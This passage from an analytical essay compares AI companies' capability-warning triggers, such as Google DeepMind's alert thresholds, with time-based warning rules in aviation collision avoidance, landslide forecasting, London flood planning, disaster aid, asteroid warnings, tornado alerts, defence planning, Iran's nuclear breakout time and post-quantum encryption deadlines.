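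Google DeepMind also has a buffer but hasn't published its size. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training improvements. The February 2025 version replaced these intervals with a promise to test regularly. The company would set an *alert threshold*, a test result showing that a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing.

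This is effectively a lead-time trigger, since someone has to estimate how far the model will progress by the next test. The company acts when the lead time may be shorter than the testing interval, but this doesn't account for how long a safeguard takes to prepare. If tests are six months apart and a safeguard takes 12 months, an alert that gives six months' notice leaves the safeguard six months late. As with a precursor ability, the company would need up to 18 months' warning, which covers the 12 months of preparation and up to six months between tests.

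Critics object that the framework does not specify how large the buffer is, in months or in test scores. Google DeepMind wrote that it might test more often or change the alert threshold if the pace of progress suggested that the buffer was no longer adequate. Few company policies link the pace of progress so directly to the timing of an alarm. But the company did not commit to doing either, and without knowing the buffer's size, outsiders cannot tell when it should.

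## What do warning systems for natural and mechanical hazards show?

Pilots, mine engineers and flood planners have used time-based warning rules for decades, and they usually publish the numbers. Their response times range from a few seconds in a cockpit to thirty years for a flood barrier.

### Aircraft on a collision course

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large passenger aircraft tracks nearby aircraft and estimates the time to closest approach by dividing their distance by their closing speed. Two jets closing at 900 knots are almost nine nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they meet, while two closing at 240 knots are only 2.3 miles apart. A limit set in seconds gives both pairs the same notice, whereas a limit set in miles would give the faster pair much less. Similarly, an AI company that relies on a buffer measured in capability gets less notice when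 capability grows faster.

TCAS alerts the crew in two steps. According to slides from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, the first alert comes 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. A voice calls out "Traffic, traffic", and the pilots look for the other aircraft but must not manoeuvre. At 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS gives an instruction for avoiding it, such as to climb, unless the two aircraft will pass far enough apart anyway. These times are shortest near the ground, where aircraft routinely fly close together.

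Time alone is a poor guide when aircraft approach each other slowly. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 10 knots would take three minutes to meet, but if one turns and the closing speed rises to 240 knots, they have under eight seconds. The collision-avoidance system TCAS therefore also alerts pilots when aircraft are very close, whatever their closing speed. The distance threshold for an instruction to manoeuvre ranges from 0.2 to 1.1 nautical miles. An AI model that is just below a dangerous threshold and improving slowly presents the same problem. Its lead time may look long, but better supporting software could carry it over the threshold within weeks. To guard against this, safeguards could also be triggered when the model's test scores come within a set margin of the threshold, even if the estimated lead time is long.

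*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007) credits TCAS, which more than 25,000 aircraft then carried, with preventing several catastrophic accidents. But it works only if pilots obey quickly. American guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation warns that crews may hesitate because of an air traffic controller's clearance or fear of a later investigation. Over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, TCAS instructed one crew to climb while a controller told them to descend. They descended and collided with another aircraft that was descending on its own TCAS instruction, and 71 people died. A company that adopts a trigger for AI safeguards should decide in advance whether a manager can overrule it.

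The wording of an instruction matters too. According to the FAA, a later version of TCAS replaced the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off" to make it clearer that the pilot must climb or descend less steeply.

TCAS works as intended but often gives alerts during normal, safe flights, according to the FAA's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (2014). A common case is an aircraft climbing towards an assigned height 1,000 feet below another aircraft. TCAS projects the climb forward and predicts a collision, although the pilot is about to level off. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the problem is hard to fix because sensors are noisy and pilots behave in different ways. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and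 Olson, 2013) adds that engineers find the TCAS rules difficult to modify.

Its successor, ACAS X, uses probabilities and costs. Engineers assign a cost to a collision, to an alert and to a change of instruction, and estimate how likely the aircraft are to move in various ways over the next few seconds. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation. This resembles the cost-loss rule, except that waiting for more information is one of the options.

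Suppose an aircraft collision-warning system assigns a penalty of 1 to an alert and 100,000 to a collision, and there is a 90 percent chance that the other aircraft will level off within five seconds. If the system waits, it has a 10 percent chance of needing to alert after all, and a manoeuvre that late has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing. The expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × (1 + 1), or 0.2, which is less than the penalty of 1 for alerting now, so the system should wait. If a late manoeuvre would fail once in 5,000 times, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.1 × (1 + 20), or 2.1, so the system should alert at once. An AI company deciding whether to wait for its next forecast faces the same comparison.

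*ACAS X*, a page from MGHPCC, an American computing centre that supports this research, reports far fewer nuisance alerts and better safety in billions of simulated flight hours. This is evidence for probability triggers, at least for hazards that engineers can simulate realistically. Engineers built these simulations from recordings of real air traffic. Nobody has comparable recordings of AI catastrophes, so AI companies are closer to the position of the engineers who built TCAS, whose cruder rule saved lives for years before anyone could replace it.

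### Slopes that are about to collapse

A rock slope often creeps faster and faster before it collapses. In the 1980s, laboratory tests on artificial landslides in Japan suggested a way to forecast the date, called the *inverse-velocity method*. Engineers plot one divided by the slope's speed against time. If the points fall on a straight line, the slope should fail at about the time when the line reaches zero, because the speed would then be infinite.

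Suppose a slope moves 10 millimetres a day on day 0, 12.5 on day 10 and 20 on day 25. The inverse speeds are 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. They fall by 0.002 a day, so a straight line through them reaches zero on day 50.

Each doubling of the speed takes half as long as the one before, so a forecast based on a constant doubling time would miss the collapse. The speed doubled in 25 days, so that forecast would put it at 40 millimetres a day on day 50, which would not look disastrous. AI forecasters also have to choose between a constant doubling time and a shrinking one. Engineers can choose the shrinking one because they understand how rock under a steady load weakens and breaks, but AI forecasters have no such theory.

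In *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines*, Rose and Hungr report three successful forecasts of large mine collapses, the largest involving 18 million cubic metres of rock. The forecasts were made between two weeks and three months ahead, which is enough time to move people and machinery, but we can't tell from three successes how often the method fails.

The method looks more accurate in hindsight than in live use, because an analyst studying a past landslide knows that the slope collapsed and can identify when the final acceleration began. An engineer watching a live slope knows neither, and small measurement errors early on can shift the forecast by many days. If the engineer draws the line through the last two readings and the speed on day 25 is measured 10 percent too low, at 18 millimetres, the forecast moves from day 50 to day 59. A reading 10 percent too high moves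 it to day 45. With readings on days 40 and 45, the same percentage error in the second reading shifts the forecast by only about a day, so the method is most accurate when the least time is left to act.

Norwegian geologists monitored the slope Veslemannen for five years before it collapsed in September 2019. In their abstract on ScienceGate, they describe the inverse-velocity method as having little value at first but being useful in the final phase. They managed the danger mainly with thresholds for the slope's speed. The slope repeatedly accelerated in the rain and then slowed down, and the authorities evacuated the area below it 16 times. The geologists thought it especially important to explain to residents that the highest hazard level was not a prediction of a landslide.

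*When is a rock slope going to fail?* describes a real-time method for forecasting when a slope will fail, and attributes its accuracy mainly to how often engineers take measurements and how noisy those measurements are. The type of rock and the kind of sensor seem to matter less. This is a reason to test AI models more often and measure them more precisely, though even excellent measurements would not show whether the trend will continue.

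### London's flood defences

The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which covers tidal flooding in and around London, comes closest to a lead-time trigger for AI. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008), in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*, set out its rule. Planners choose something they can measure, such as sea level, and identify the level at which the existing defences will no longer be good enough. They forecast when the sea will reach that level, then subtract the time needed to plan and build new defences. The result is the date by which someone must decide. (Flood planners call the building time the "lead time", whereas for an AI safeguard it would be part of the response time.)

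The forecast gives a range of dates, and the planners use the early end. If they expect to reach a limit in 2070 but think 2060 is plausible, and the work takes 30 years, they should decide by 2030 instead of 2040. This is the same precaution as using a low percentile of lead time.

Reeder and Ranger explain in *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* that the planners chose this approach partly because climate scientists could not provide a complete set of probabilities for future sea levels. The planners therefore started with the limits of the defences. At first, they assumed that extreme water levels could rise at most 4.2 metres by 2100. Later modelling lowered that maximum to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres, but the near-term recommendations did not change. That is encouraging for AI, where forecasters also disagree most about the distant future.

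The plan's first full update came in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* gives these changes:

| Step | Deadline in the 2012 plan | Deadline in the 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the Thames Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide whether to upgrade or replace the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
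| Have the upgrade or replacement working | 2070 | 2070 |

The deadline for raising the upstream walls moved 15 years earlier in 11 years, a shortening rate of about 1.4. The Thames Barrier's gates need maintenance, so the Environment Agency wants to close them no more than 50 times a year on average. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open more often. In *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool*, Brand and Haigh describe the simulation that led to the new date, which combined updated climate data with natural tidal cycles.

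The monitoring review in the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) found no statistically significant increase in Thames Barrier closures, although the sea had risen by 3.6 millimetres a year since 1990, compared with an average of 1.4 since 1911. An agency that waited for closures to increase would have kept the 2065 deadline. Ramsbottom and Reeder had warned that monitoring might not detect a change until it was too late to respond, and advised planners to stay in close contact with climate scientists. AI companies run a similar risk of responding too late if they act only on tests of finished models.

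The Environment Agency moved the decision about the barrier earlier for a different reason. The replacement still has to be working by 2070, but the agency now allows 30 years instead of 20 between the decision and that date, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It also raised the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Planners who had studied the estuary for years had underestimated that time by a factor of two or three. An AI company estimating how long it needs to build a new kind of security could easily make an error as large.

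Even the new dates may be too late. In August, the local news site The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it took the full 30 years, work would need to start between 2020 and 2030. If ministers waited until the 2040 deadline to decide, the new barrier could be ten to twenty years late. The 30-year figure is plausible, since the existing barrier took nearly that long, from the flood of 1953 to 1982, according to the University of Southampton.

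The Environment Agency has made its flood plan easier to adjust. According to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, a new forecast can change the deadlines for raising the defences but not the heights they must reach. The agency also wants to secure land for every option until it chooses one. An AI company could similarly fix its safeguards in advance, let only their starting dates change, and reserve the buildings and equipment that take longest to obtain.

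The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* schedules monitoring every five years and a full update every ten, for a London flood-defence project that takes thirty years. For a safeguard that takes twelve months, the same proportions would mean monitoring every two months and a full update every four. A company that checks its forecast every six months is checking far less often, relative to its response time, than the Environment Agency.

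### Aid before a disaster

The Red Cross uses rules that combine time with probability. Aid agencies traditionally raise money after a disaster, when it is too late to prevent much of the suffering. Under *forecast-based financing*, a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society agrees beforehand what forecast level will trigger action, what its staff will do and how much money they will receive. Once the forecast reaches that level, the money is available without a new appeal.

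Coughlan de Perez and colleagues (2016), in *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action*, developed flood-forecast triggers for the Ugandan Red Cross. For each action, they asked how long its benefits would last and how often the organisation was willing to act in vain. Handing out water purification tablets that keep for a month is still worthwhile if the flood comes in the third week, but building a sandbag wall that lasts only a few days would count as a false alarm. An AI safeguard that remains useful for years is therefore less wasteful to build early than one that companies must redesign for every new model.

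In Bangladesh in 2017, the Red Crescent gave about $60 each to roughly 1,000 poor households before a flood. Gros and colleagues (2019) compared them with similar households that received nothing and found that the money improved recipients' access to food and helped them avoid expensive debt. The study was not randomised, so other differences between the households may explain part of the benefit.

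In a later United Nations scheme in Bangladesh, a ten-day forecast put agencies on standby, and a more reliable five-day forecast released most of the money. This two-step approach works well when preparation is cheap and the main action is expensive, as with preparing and then activating the highest level of AI security.

Agreeing on funding in advance may matter as much as choosing the right forecast. Anthropic delayed the first phase of its isolated-network project in 2026 because it needed the staff elsewhere, a problem that a better forecast would not have solved.

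### Asteroids

Asteroid warnings combine an object's size, the probability of impact and the time left. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space institutions, issues a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1 percent chance of hitting the Earth. A second group, made up of space agencies, has its own criteria for what should happen next:

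| Action | Minimum size | Chance of impact | Time to possible impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start planning a space mission to deflect it | 50 metres | More than 1% | Within 50 years |
| Start preparing people on the ground | 20 metres | More than 10% | Within 20 years |

A space mission takes longer to organise than an evacuation, so planning for it starts further ahead and at a lower probability.

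In December 2024, astronomers discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, and found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. They estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. The chance of impact passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the network issued a warning under its rule. NASA's estimate rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell below 0.01 percent within a week.

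It is normal for an asteroid's estimated chance of impact to rise before it falls. Astronomers calculate a band of space that the asteroid will pass through, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of that band that the Earth takes up. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so a 1 percent chance corresponds to a band of about 1.3 million kilometres. New observations narrow the band. If the Earth is still inside when the band has shrunk to 410,000 kilometres, the chance rises to 3.1 percent. Usually, the band then narrows further until the Earth is outside it, and the chance drops to almost nothing.

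The warning was not a mistake, because about 99 in 100 warnings issued at 1 percent will end this way if forecasters are well calibrated. Acting on it also cost little, since the first steps were telescope observations and planning meetings. If the rule had required the space agencies to build a spacecraft at 1 percent, they would have started a very expensive project in January 2025, a month before learning that it was unnecessary.

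Astronomers knew the date of the asteroid's possible impact almost eight years ahead but not whether it would hit, so probability was the natural trigger. Lead time is the natural trigger for many AI abilities because forecasters are fairly sure that these abilities will come but do not know when.

### Tornadoes and false alarms

Tornado warnings provide the best evidence on how repeated false alarms affect people. The US National Weather Service issues thousands of these warnings, and about three in four are false.

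*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in areas with different records of false alarms, controlling for other differences between the storms and places. Expected deaths from a tornado were 12 to 29 percent higher where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, probably because people who have heard many false alarms are slower to take shelter.

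Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found, in four surveys of more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern United States, that the actual share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether people took shelter. Most respondents did not know the true share and thought warnings were more accurate than they were.

Simmons and Sutter counted deaths but did not observe what people did, and places with many false alarms may be more dangerous in ways their data missed. Lim and colleagues relied on people's own reports of their behaviour, which may be inaccurate. The evidence suggests that false alarms probably do some harm, but it does not suggest that people ignore warnings after a few of them. AI companies might tolerate fewer false alarms than householders do, because each one could cost them millions of dollars and the people paying would know exactly how many there had been.

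A warning system that reduces false alarms without improving its forecasts will miss more real events. Brooks and Correia (2018) examined 30 years of tornado warnings and found a sharp change in 2012, when the weather service shortened the duration of its warnings and seemed to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. False alarms became less common, but forecasters also missed more tornadoes and gave less notice. They had become more reluctant to warn without getting better at telling dangerous storms from harmless ones. Similarly, a company that switches from the 10th to the 50th percentile of lead time after a false alarm will start fewer safeguards too early but more of them too late, and its forecasts will be no more accurate than before.

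Longer notice does not always help. In a study of tornadoes between 1986 and 2002, Simmons and Sutter (2008) found that warnings of up to about 15 minutes reduced deaths. Tornadoes with longer warnings killed more people than those with none, but that result depended on five very deadly storms, so they did not consider it conclusive. Still, extra time probably helps little once everyone has reached a shelter.

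However, people do not always act on a warning immediately. After a tornado killed more than 150 people in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the weather service's review found that most of the residents it interviewed had not taken shelter at the first warning. Many looked for confirmation first, and some went outside to check the sky. Anthropic similarly spent months debating whether its research had doubled in speed. A company should allow for such delays when it estimates its response time.

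### How far the comparison with AI holds

Engineers can directly measure the distance between two aircraft or how fast a slope is moving, but AI companies have to infer a model's abilities from imperfect tests. Outsiders know even less, because companies do not always disclose their strongest models. If TCAS distance measurements were as uncertain as METR's time horizon estimates, which are often uncertain by a factor of two, the system would either alert constantly or miss real dangers.

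Physics also limits how wrong the other forecasts can be. An asteroid follows its orbit, and the sea cannot rise by a metre in a month. A ten-year update cycle is enough for London's flood plan because even a major revision leaves decades to act. But Kokotajlo's estimated lead time to a Superhuman AI Researcher roughly halved in three months. A company cannot remove this difference by copying flood planners' procedures, because a sudden enough breakthrough would come before the next review, however often reviews were scheduled.

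The shortage of repeated events is an even harder problem. The weather service can learn from records of thousands of tornadoes that a certain radar pattern is followed by a tornado in a quarter of cases. An AI company has no such record for a threshold that no model has yet crossed.

London's flood planners, like AI companies, lack repeated events to learn from, because the city has only one barrier to replace. They have managed without a track record by planning around the earliest date in the forecast range and lengthening their estimate of the building time when experience showed it was too short. The most useful part of forecast-based aid, settling the money and the decision before the forecast arrives, also depends little on physics. AI companies could adopt these practices even if their forecasts remain poor.

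A warning does not change how any of these hazards behaves, but rival companies and governments may speed up AI development when they learn that a dangerous ability is close.

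## What do warning times in defence, nuclear policy and encryption show?

As with AI, the danger in defence, nuclear policy and encryption comes from technical progress and other people's decisions. Governments have still planned around estimated warning times in these fields, and have done so in defence since 1919.

### Britain's Ten-Year Rule

In August 1919, the British cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. Winston Churchill, then minister for war and air, had suggested the rule, which was meant to help the chancellor cut spending after the First World War. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could ever say war was impossible within the next ten years.

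Under the original wording, the ten years would have run out in 1929. In 1928, with Churchill now chancellor, the cabinet made the rule renew itself daily, so planners always assumed ten years of peace from the current day. The expected date of war then moved a month later every month, which is a shortening rate of minus one. Because lead time stayed at ten years, a trigger set at any shorter lead time could never have fired.

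The assumption was correct in 1928, since Britain did not go to war until September 1939, but it became wrong in September 1929. When the cabinet dropped it in March 1932, war was seven and a half years away, so the official figure of ten years was two and a half years too long. Many AI forecasts have been wrong by more than that. The worse fault was that nobody had to check the figure. The heads of the armed forces complained that the rule had left serious gaps in all three services, and the cabinet dropped the rule only after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

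Historians disagree about how much harm the rule did. Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* gives the traditional account that spending slipped and major gaps opened while the rule guided policy. But John Ferris showed in the 1980s that the rule had little effect on the services' plans before 1924, so it cannot explain the steep cuts straight after the war. According to Prospect's *Myths of appeasement*, Ferris also found that Britain spent more on defence in the 1920s than any other country. The Treasury did use the rule to hold down budgets from about 1925, though Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, considers its effect minimal.

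Events after March 1932 suggest that money and diplomacy mattered more. Spending did not rise until the financial year 1934–35, a delay that International School History's *The Ten Year Rule* attributes to the international disarmament conference then in progress. Spending grew from £113.9 million that year to £382.5 million in 1938–39, or from 2.8 to 7.7 percent of national income, but ministers still held it back. RUSI's *Problems of Setting Strategic Priorities* describes how Sir Thomas Inskip, who reviewed defence policy in 1937 and 1938, accepted the Treasury's case that Britain needed a stable economy to win a long war. Rearmament was also taking factories away from exports.

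The rule was probably most useful to the Treasury as an argument against defence spending, and a Treasury short of money would have found other arguments. But The Political Quarterly points out that the government abandoned the assumption and then put off the investment. Dropping the rule did not commit ministers to prepare, and the two-year delay used up more than a quarter of the time left before the war. From 1934, Britain's service chiefs planned to be ready for war by 1939, a fixed date that left them less time each year, whereas the rule had always assumed another ten years.

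### Australia's ten years of warning

Australian planners relied on a similar figure for much longer, assuming they would have ten years' warning of a major conventional attack. RUSI's *Australia's Defence Strategic Update* traces the belief that Australia faced no plausible military threat back about 50 years.

The British had assumed ten years of peace, whereas the Australians assumed ten years of *notice*. Notice is the time between the first clear signs of an attack and the attack itself. An estimate of ten years' notice can stay correct indefinitely, because an enemy that has not started preparing still needs the full ten years. Notice can also be short for decades without a war. For AI, notice would be the time between a precursor and the dangerous ability.

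In July 2020, Australia's defence minister announced that the ten-year assumption was no longer valid. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Speech* (2020), a review had found the country's security deteriorating far faster than anyone could have predicted four years earlier. But the department's *Factsheet Strategic Update* (2020) describes intense conflict in the region as "still remote", though less remote than before. This gives some support to time-based triggers, because officials changed their planning when the expected warning time shrank, without first concluding that an attack was probable.

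The change affected what Australia planned to buy. The Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* promised about A$270 billion over ten years for new and upgraded equipment, including longer-range weapons and more secure supply chains. However, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, pointed out that the government had proposed no growth in defence spending beyond its 2016 promises. The A$270 billion is therefore weak evidence that the shorter warning time made Australia spend more.

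The Australian government was open about the change, which another Lowy Institute article contrasts with Britain quietly letting its rule lapse. But Australia did not replace ten years with another number, and a planner who knows only that warning time is now less than ten years cannot tell whether to order a weapon that takes eight years to build. ASPI (2021), from another think tank, tried to define the new warning time and considered possible conflicts separately, including Taiwan, Korea, the South Pacific and cyber operations. AI companies also need separate estimates, since a model may become dangerous in cybersecurity years before it can help anyone make a biological weapon.

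### Iran's breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if its leaders decided to. Albright and Burkhard, in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, assume that 25 kilograms is enough. Like Australia's ten-year warning time, breakout time measures how much notice there would be. It does not predict when Iran will have a bomb or whether it will try to build one.

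In the basic calculation, breakout time is the enrichment work remaining divided by the rate at which Iran's centrifuges can do it. Most of the work comes early. Uranium enriched to 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. If a bomb's worth takes 5,000 units of work and the centrifuges can do 5,000 a year, breakout from natural uranium takes a year. Starting from 20 percent, 500 units remain, which take about five weeks. At 60 percent, figures in Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* imply that about 96 units remain, which take a week. In this example, Iran could cut its breakout time from a year to a week without adding centrifuges.

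When the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal began, Iran's breakout time was a matter of weeks. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) reports that American negotiators had instructions to lengthen it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more. They then worked out which limits on uranium and centrifuges would achieve this. CSIS's *Iran's Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* calculates that the limits would have lasted until about 2026. Governments could try the same with AI by limiting development so that lead time stays longer than the time they need to respond.

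The one-year figure depended on an assumption about how fast Iran could rebuild. The deal let Iran keep its removed centrifuges intact in storage, and according to a Belfer Center policy brief, engineers could plausibly have reinstalled them all within 45 days. With the centrifuges it was running before the deal, Iran could have enriched enough natural uranium for a bomb in four to five months. With all 15,000 of its older centrifuges, it would have needed three months or less.

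Published estimates since then have covered different things:

| Date | Estimated time | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2015 deal | 1.0 to 1.6 months | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| 2018 | About 12 months | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| February 2020 | 3.8 months | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| June 2022 | Zero | Enough 60 percent uranium for one bomb |
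| February 2023 | About 12 days | Weapons-grade uranium for one bomb |
| May 2026 | 9 to 12 months | Weapons-grade uranium and a usable bomb |

The estimate from before the deal comes from the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, and appeared in IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*. The figures for 2018 and 2023 come from KEYT's report of testimony to Congress by Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official. Between those two dates, the United States left the deal and Iran stopped observing its limits. According to NDTV, Iran held 5.5 tonnes of enriched uranium by February 2024, 27 times the amount the deal allowed.

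The apparent rise in Iran's breakout time from zero in 2022 to 12 days in 2023 came only from a change in definition. Albright and Burkhard (2022), in *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero*, argued that Iran could make an explosive directly from its 60 percent uranium, so they counted no time for further enrichment. They thought enriching it to weapons grade would take a few more weeks, so under their 2020 definition breakout time would have fallen from 3.8 months to a few weeks.

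The change of definition in 2026 was more misleading. Particle.news' *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran’s Nuclear Breakout Time Remains Unchanged* describes an estimate made after American and Israeli strikes on Iran in the summer of 2025. That estimate includes the time to build a bomb, which Kahl's 12 days left out, so someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the strikes had set Iran back by most of a year. Inspectors also could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. An AI company that redefines a threshold should recalculate its earlier estimates to match.

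Most of the estimates leave out the step that may take longest, which is designing and building the weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* stresses that Iran would still have to do this after it had the uranium. The estimates also assume that Iran would use all its known material and equipment. Defense One explains that breakout would take much longer if Iran used only secret sites, although inspectors would be less likely to notice. And once breakout time is close to zero, it can hardly fall further, however much the danger grows. Iran Watch calculated that Iran could enrich enough uranium for five to eight bombs in up to two weeks, but a measure of the time needed for one bomb does not distinguish that threat from a much smaller one.

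Governments had not agreed in advance to take any particular action when Iran's breakout time fell to six months, or to three, so its shortening triggered no agreed response. The 2015 deal let its members restore United Nations sanctions if Iran seriously broke its commitments, whatever the breakout time. The shrinking estimates may have made a new agreement harder to reach. CSIS warned that Iran's progress could soon make a one-year breakout time impossible to restore, which would leave less reason to revive the deal. Breakout time had been a few weeks or less for about three years before the strikes of 2025. This may have influenced the two governments that attacked, but an agreed rule would have required action much sooner, and probably of a different kind.

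### Encryption and quantum computers

Much of the world's encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. RSA, a widely used system, is secure only as long as nobody can find the two large prime factors of a public number. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a quantum computer could find them efficiently. No existing quantum computer is nearly large enough to do this, but a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a computer exists.

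Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations should therefore replace their encryption well before such a machine exists. Mosca's inequality gives the condition for being too late:

x + y > z

Here x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the move to new encryption takes, and z is the time until someone has a code-breaking machine. The last message in the old encryption goes out in year y and must stay secret until year x + y. If z is less than x + y, someone can read that message while it still needs to be secret.

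In 2015, Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that someone would be able to break RSA encryption with a 2,048-bit key by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. A hospital that had to keep records secret for eight years and needed five years to change its systems would have had to start 13 years before the encryption could be broken. It could have waited three years if it planned around 2031, but was already two years late if it planned around 2026. As with AI safeguards, the choice of percentile determined whether it had to start immediately.

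Mosca's inequality adds a secrecy period to a basic lead-time rule. This period doesn't matter for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, because a forger needs a working quantum computer at the time of the forgery. For AI, the closest parallel to a recorded encrypted message is a model whose weights are public or stolen. Nobody can take back the copies, and better supporting software may make the model dangerous years later. A company deciding whether to publish a model's weights should therefore consider what people might do with the model over its whole useful life.

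The estimated size of a quantum computer that could break 2048-bit RSA encryption has fallen sharply. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that it would need 20 million *noisy qubits*, the error-prone basic units of a quantum computer. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, made the same hardware assumptions and lowered the estimate to fewer than a million, although the calculation would take up to a week instead of eight hours.

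Much of the saving comes from better storage. A quantum computer combines many noisy qubits into one reliable *logical qubit*. Gidney's method keeps 1,280 logical qubits idle much of the time and packs them so densely that each needs 430 noisy qubits instead of 1,352. Without the denser packing, storage alone would take 1.7 million noisy qubits. Approximate arithmetic also reduces the number of logical qubits the calculation needs.

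The 20-fold reduction in the number of qubits needed did not require better hardware. If the number of qubits in the largest machines doubles every year, the reduction saves 4.3 doublings, which moves the expected arrival date more than four years earlier. This shift happens over a six-year period in which the machines improve exactly as forecast, so forecasters who tracked only the machines would have missed it.

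### Did shorter estimates move the deadlines?

*Post-quantum* encryption relies on mathematical problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. Several organisations set deadlines in 2026 for moving to it:

| Announced in 2026 | Who set the deadline | Deadline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Google | 2029 | Earlier than before |
| June | US president, for important federal systems | End of 2030 for agreeing secret keys, end of 2031 for signatures | Four to five years earlier |
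| October | NIST, the US standards agency | Discourages the old methods after 2030 and disallows them after 2035 | Same years as in the 2024 draft |
| December | Anthropic and OpenAI, for their own systems | First half of 2027 | Previously several years away |

The evidence that shorter estimates caused the change is strongest for Google. *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* attributes Google's 2029 date to progress in quantum hardware and error correction, and to new estimates of what factoring requires. EFF, a digital rights group, and Cloudflare, an internet security company, also credit new research. Cloudflare noticed that Google now prioritises authentication, which includes signatures, over protecting recorded messages, and inferred that Google is worried about a code-breaking machine as early as 2030. But Google published no rule that obliged it to act, so outsiders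 could not have predicted the new date from the research.

The American government's record is less consistent. In January 2025, President Biden told federal agencies to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as practicable". That May, Gidney's new estimate cut the expected size of the machine twentyfold. *Trump administration revises post-quantum cryptography taskings in new cyber EO* (Livesay, 2025) reports that President Trump removed Biden's instruction on 6 June, so the lower estimate evidently did not make the government hurry. A year later, Trump signed an order bringing the federal deadlines forward from 2035. The stated reason, according to The Hacker News (2026), was the danger that adversaries are already recording data to decrypt later. That danger was familiar when Mosca wrote in 2015, so it does not explain why the deadline moved in 2026. New research may have made it seem more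 urgent, but the timing alone cannot prove that.

NIST had the same research available in October 2026 but still kept 2035 as its final date, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). But Ivezic's *PQC Migration Timeline Now Tracks 162 Milestones* (2026) found that regulators in 24 jurisdictions had repeatedly brought their dates forward, and Gayton's *Post-quantum regulations converge on 2030* (2026) describes Australia, the European Union and the United States settling on similar timing. Regulators read each other's rules, so they may not each have reached 2030 from their own forecasts.

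Gidney endorsed the deadlines in NIST's draft but doubted that a large enough quantum computer would exist by 2030, explaining, "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow." This is an argument for planning around a low percentile of the estimated arrival date. Deadlines that already allow for surprises may not need to change when the estimate shortens.

The surprise in late 2026 came from tests of AI models, not from a quantum computer. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in widely used encryption while testing unreleased models. Both companies had told the American government, which had called three days earlier for a faster move to post-quantum encryption. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread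 threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, urged organisations to act quickly but referred them to its existing timelines.

This was closer to a capability trigger than to a lead-time trigger, because the companies acted on something their models had already helped to find. It also exposed a gap in how people had been using Mosca's inequality: they usually took z to be the time until a quantum computer could break the code, but it should be the time until any method can. Suppose a quantum computer and a new mathematical method each have a 10 percent chance of breaking a code before an organisation has replaced it. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19 percent. An AI company could make the same mistake by forecasting when its own next model will cross a threshold while ignoring rivals' models and better tools for its current model.

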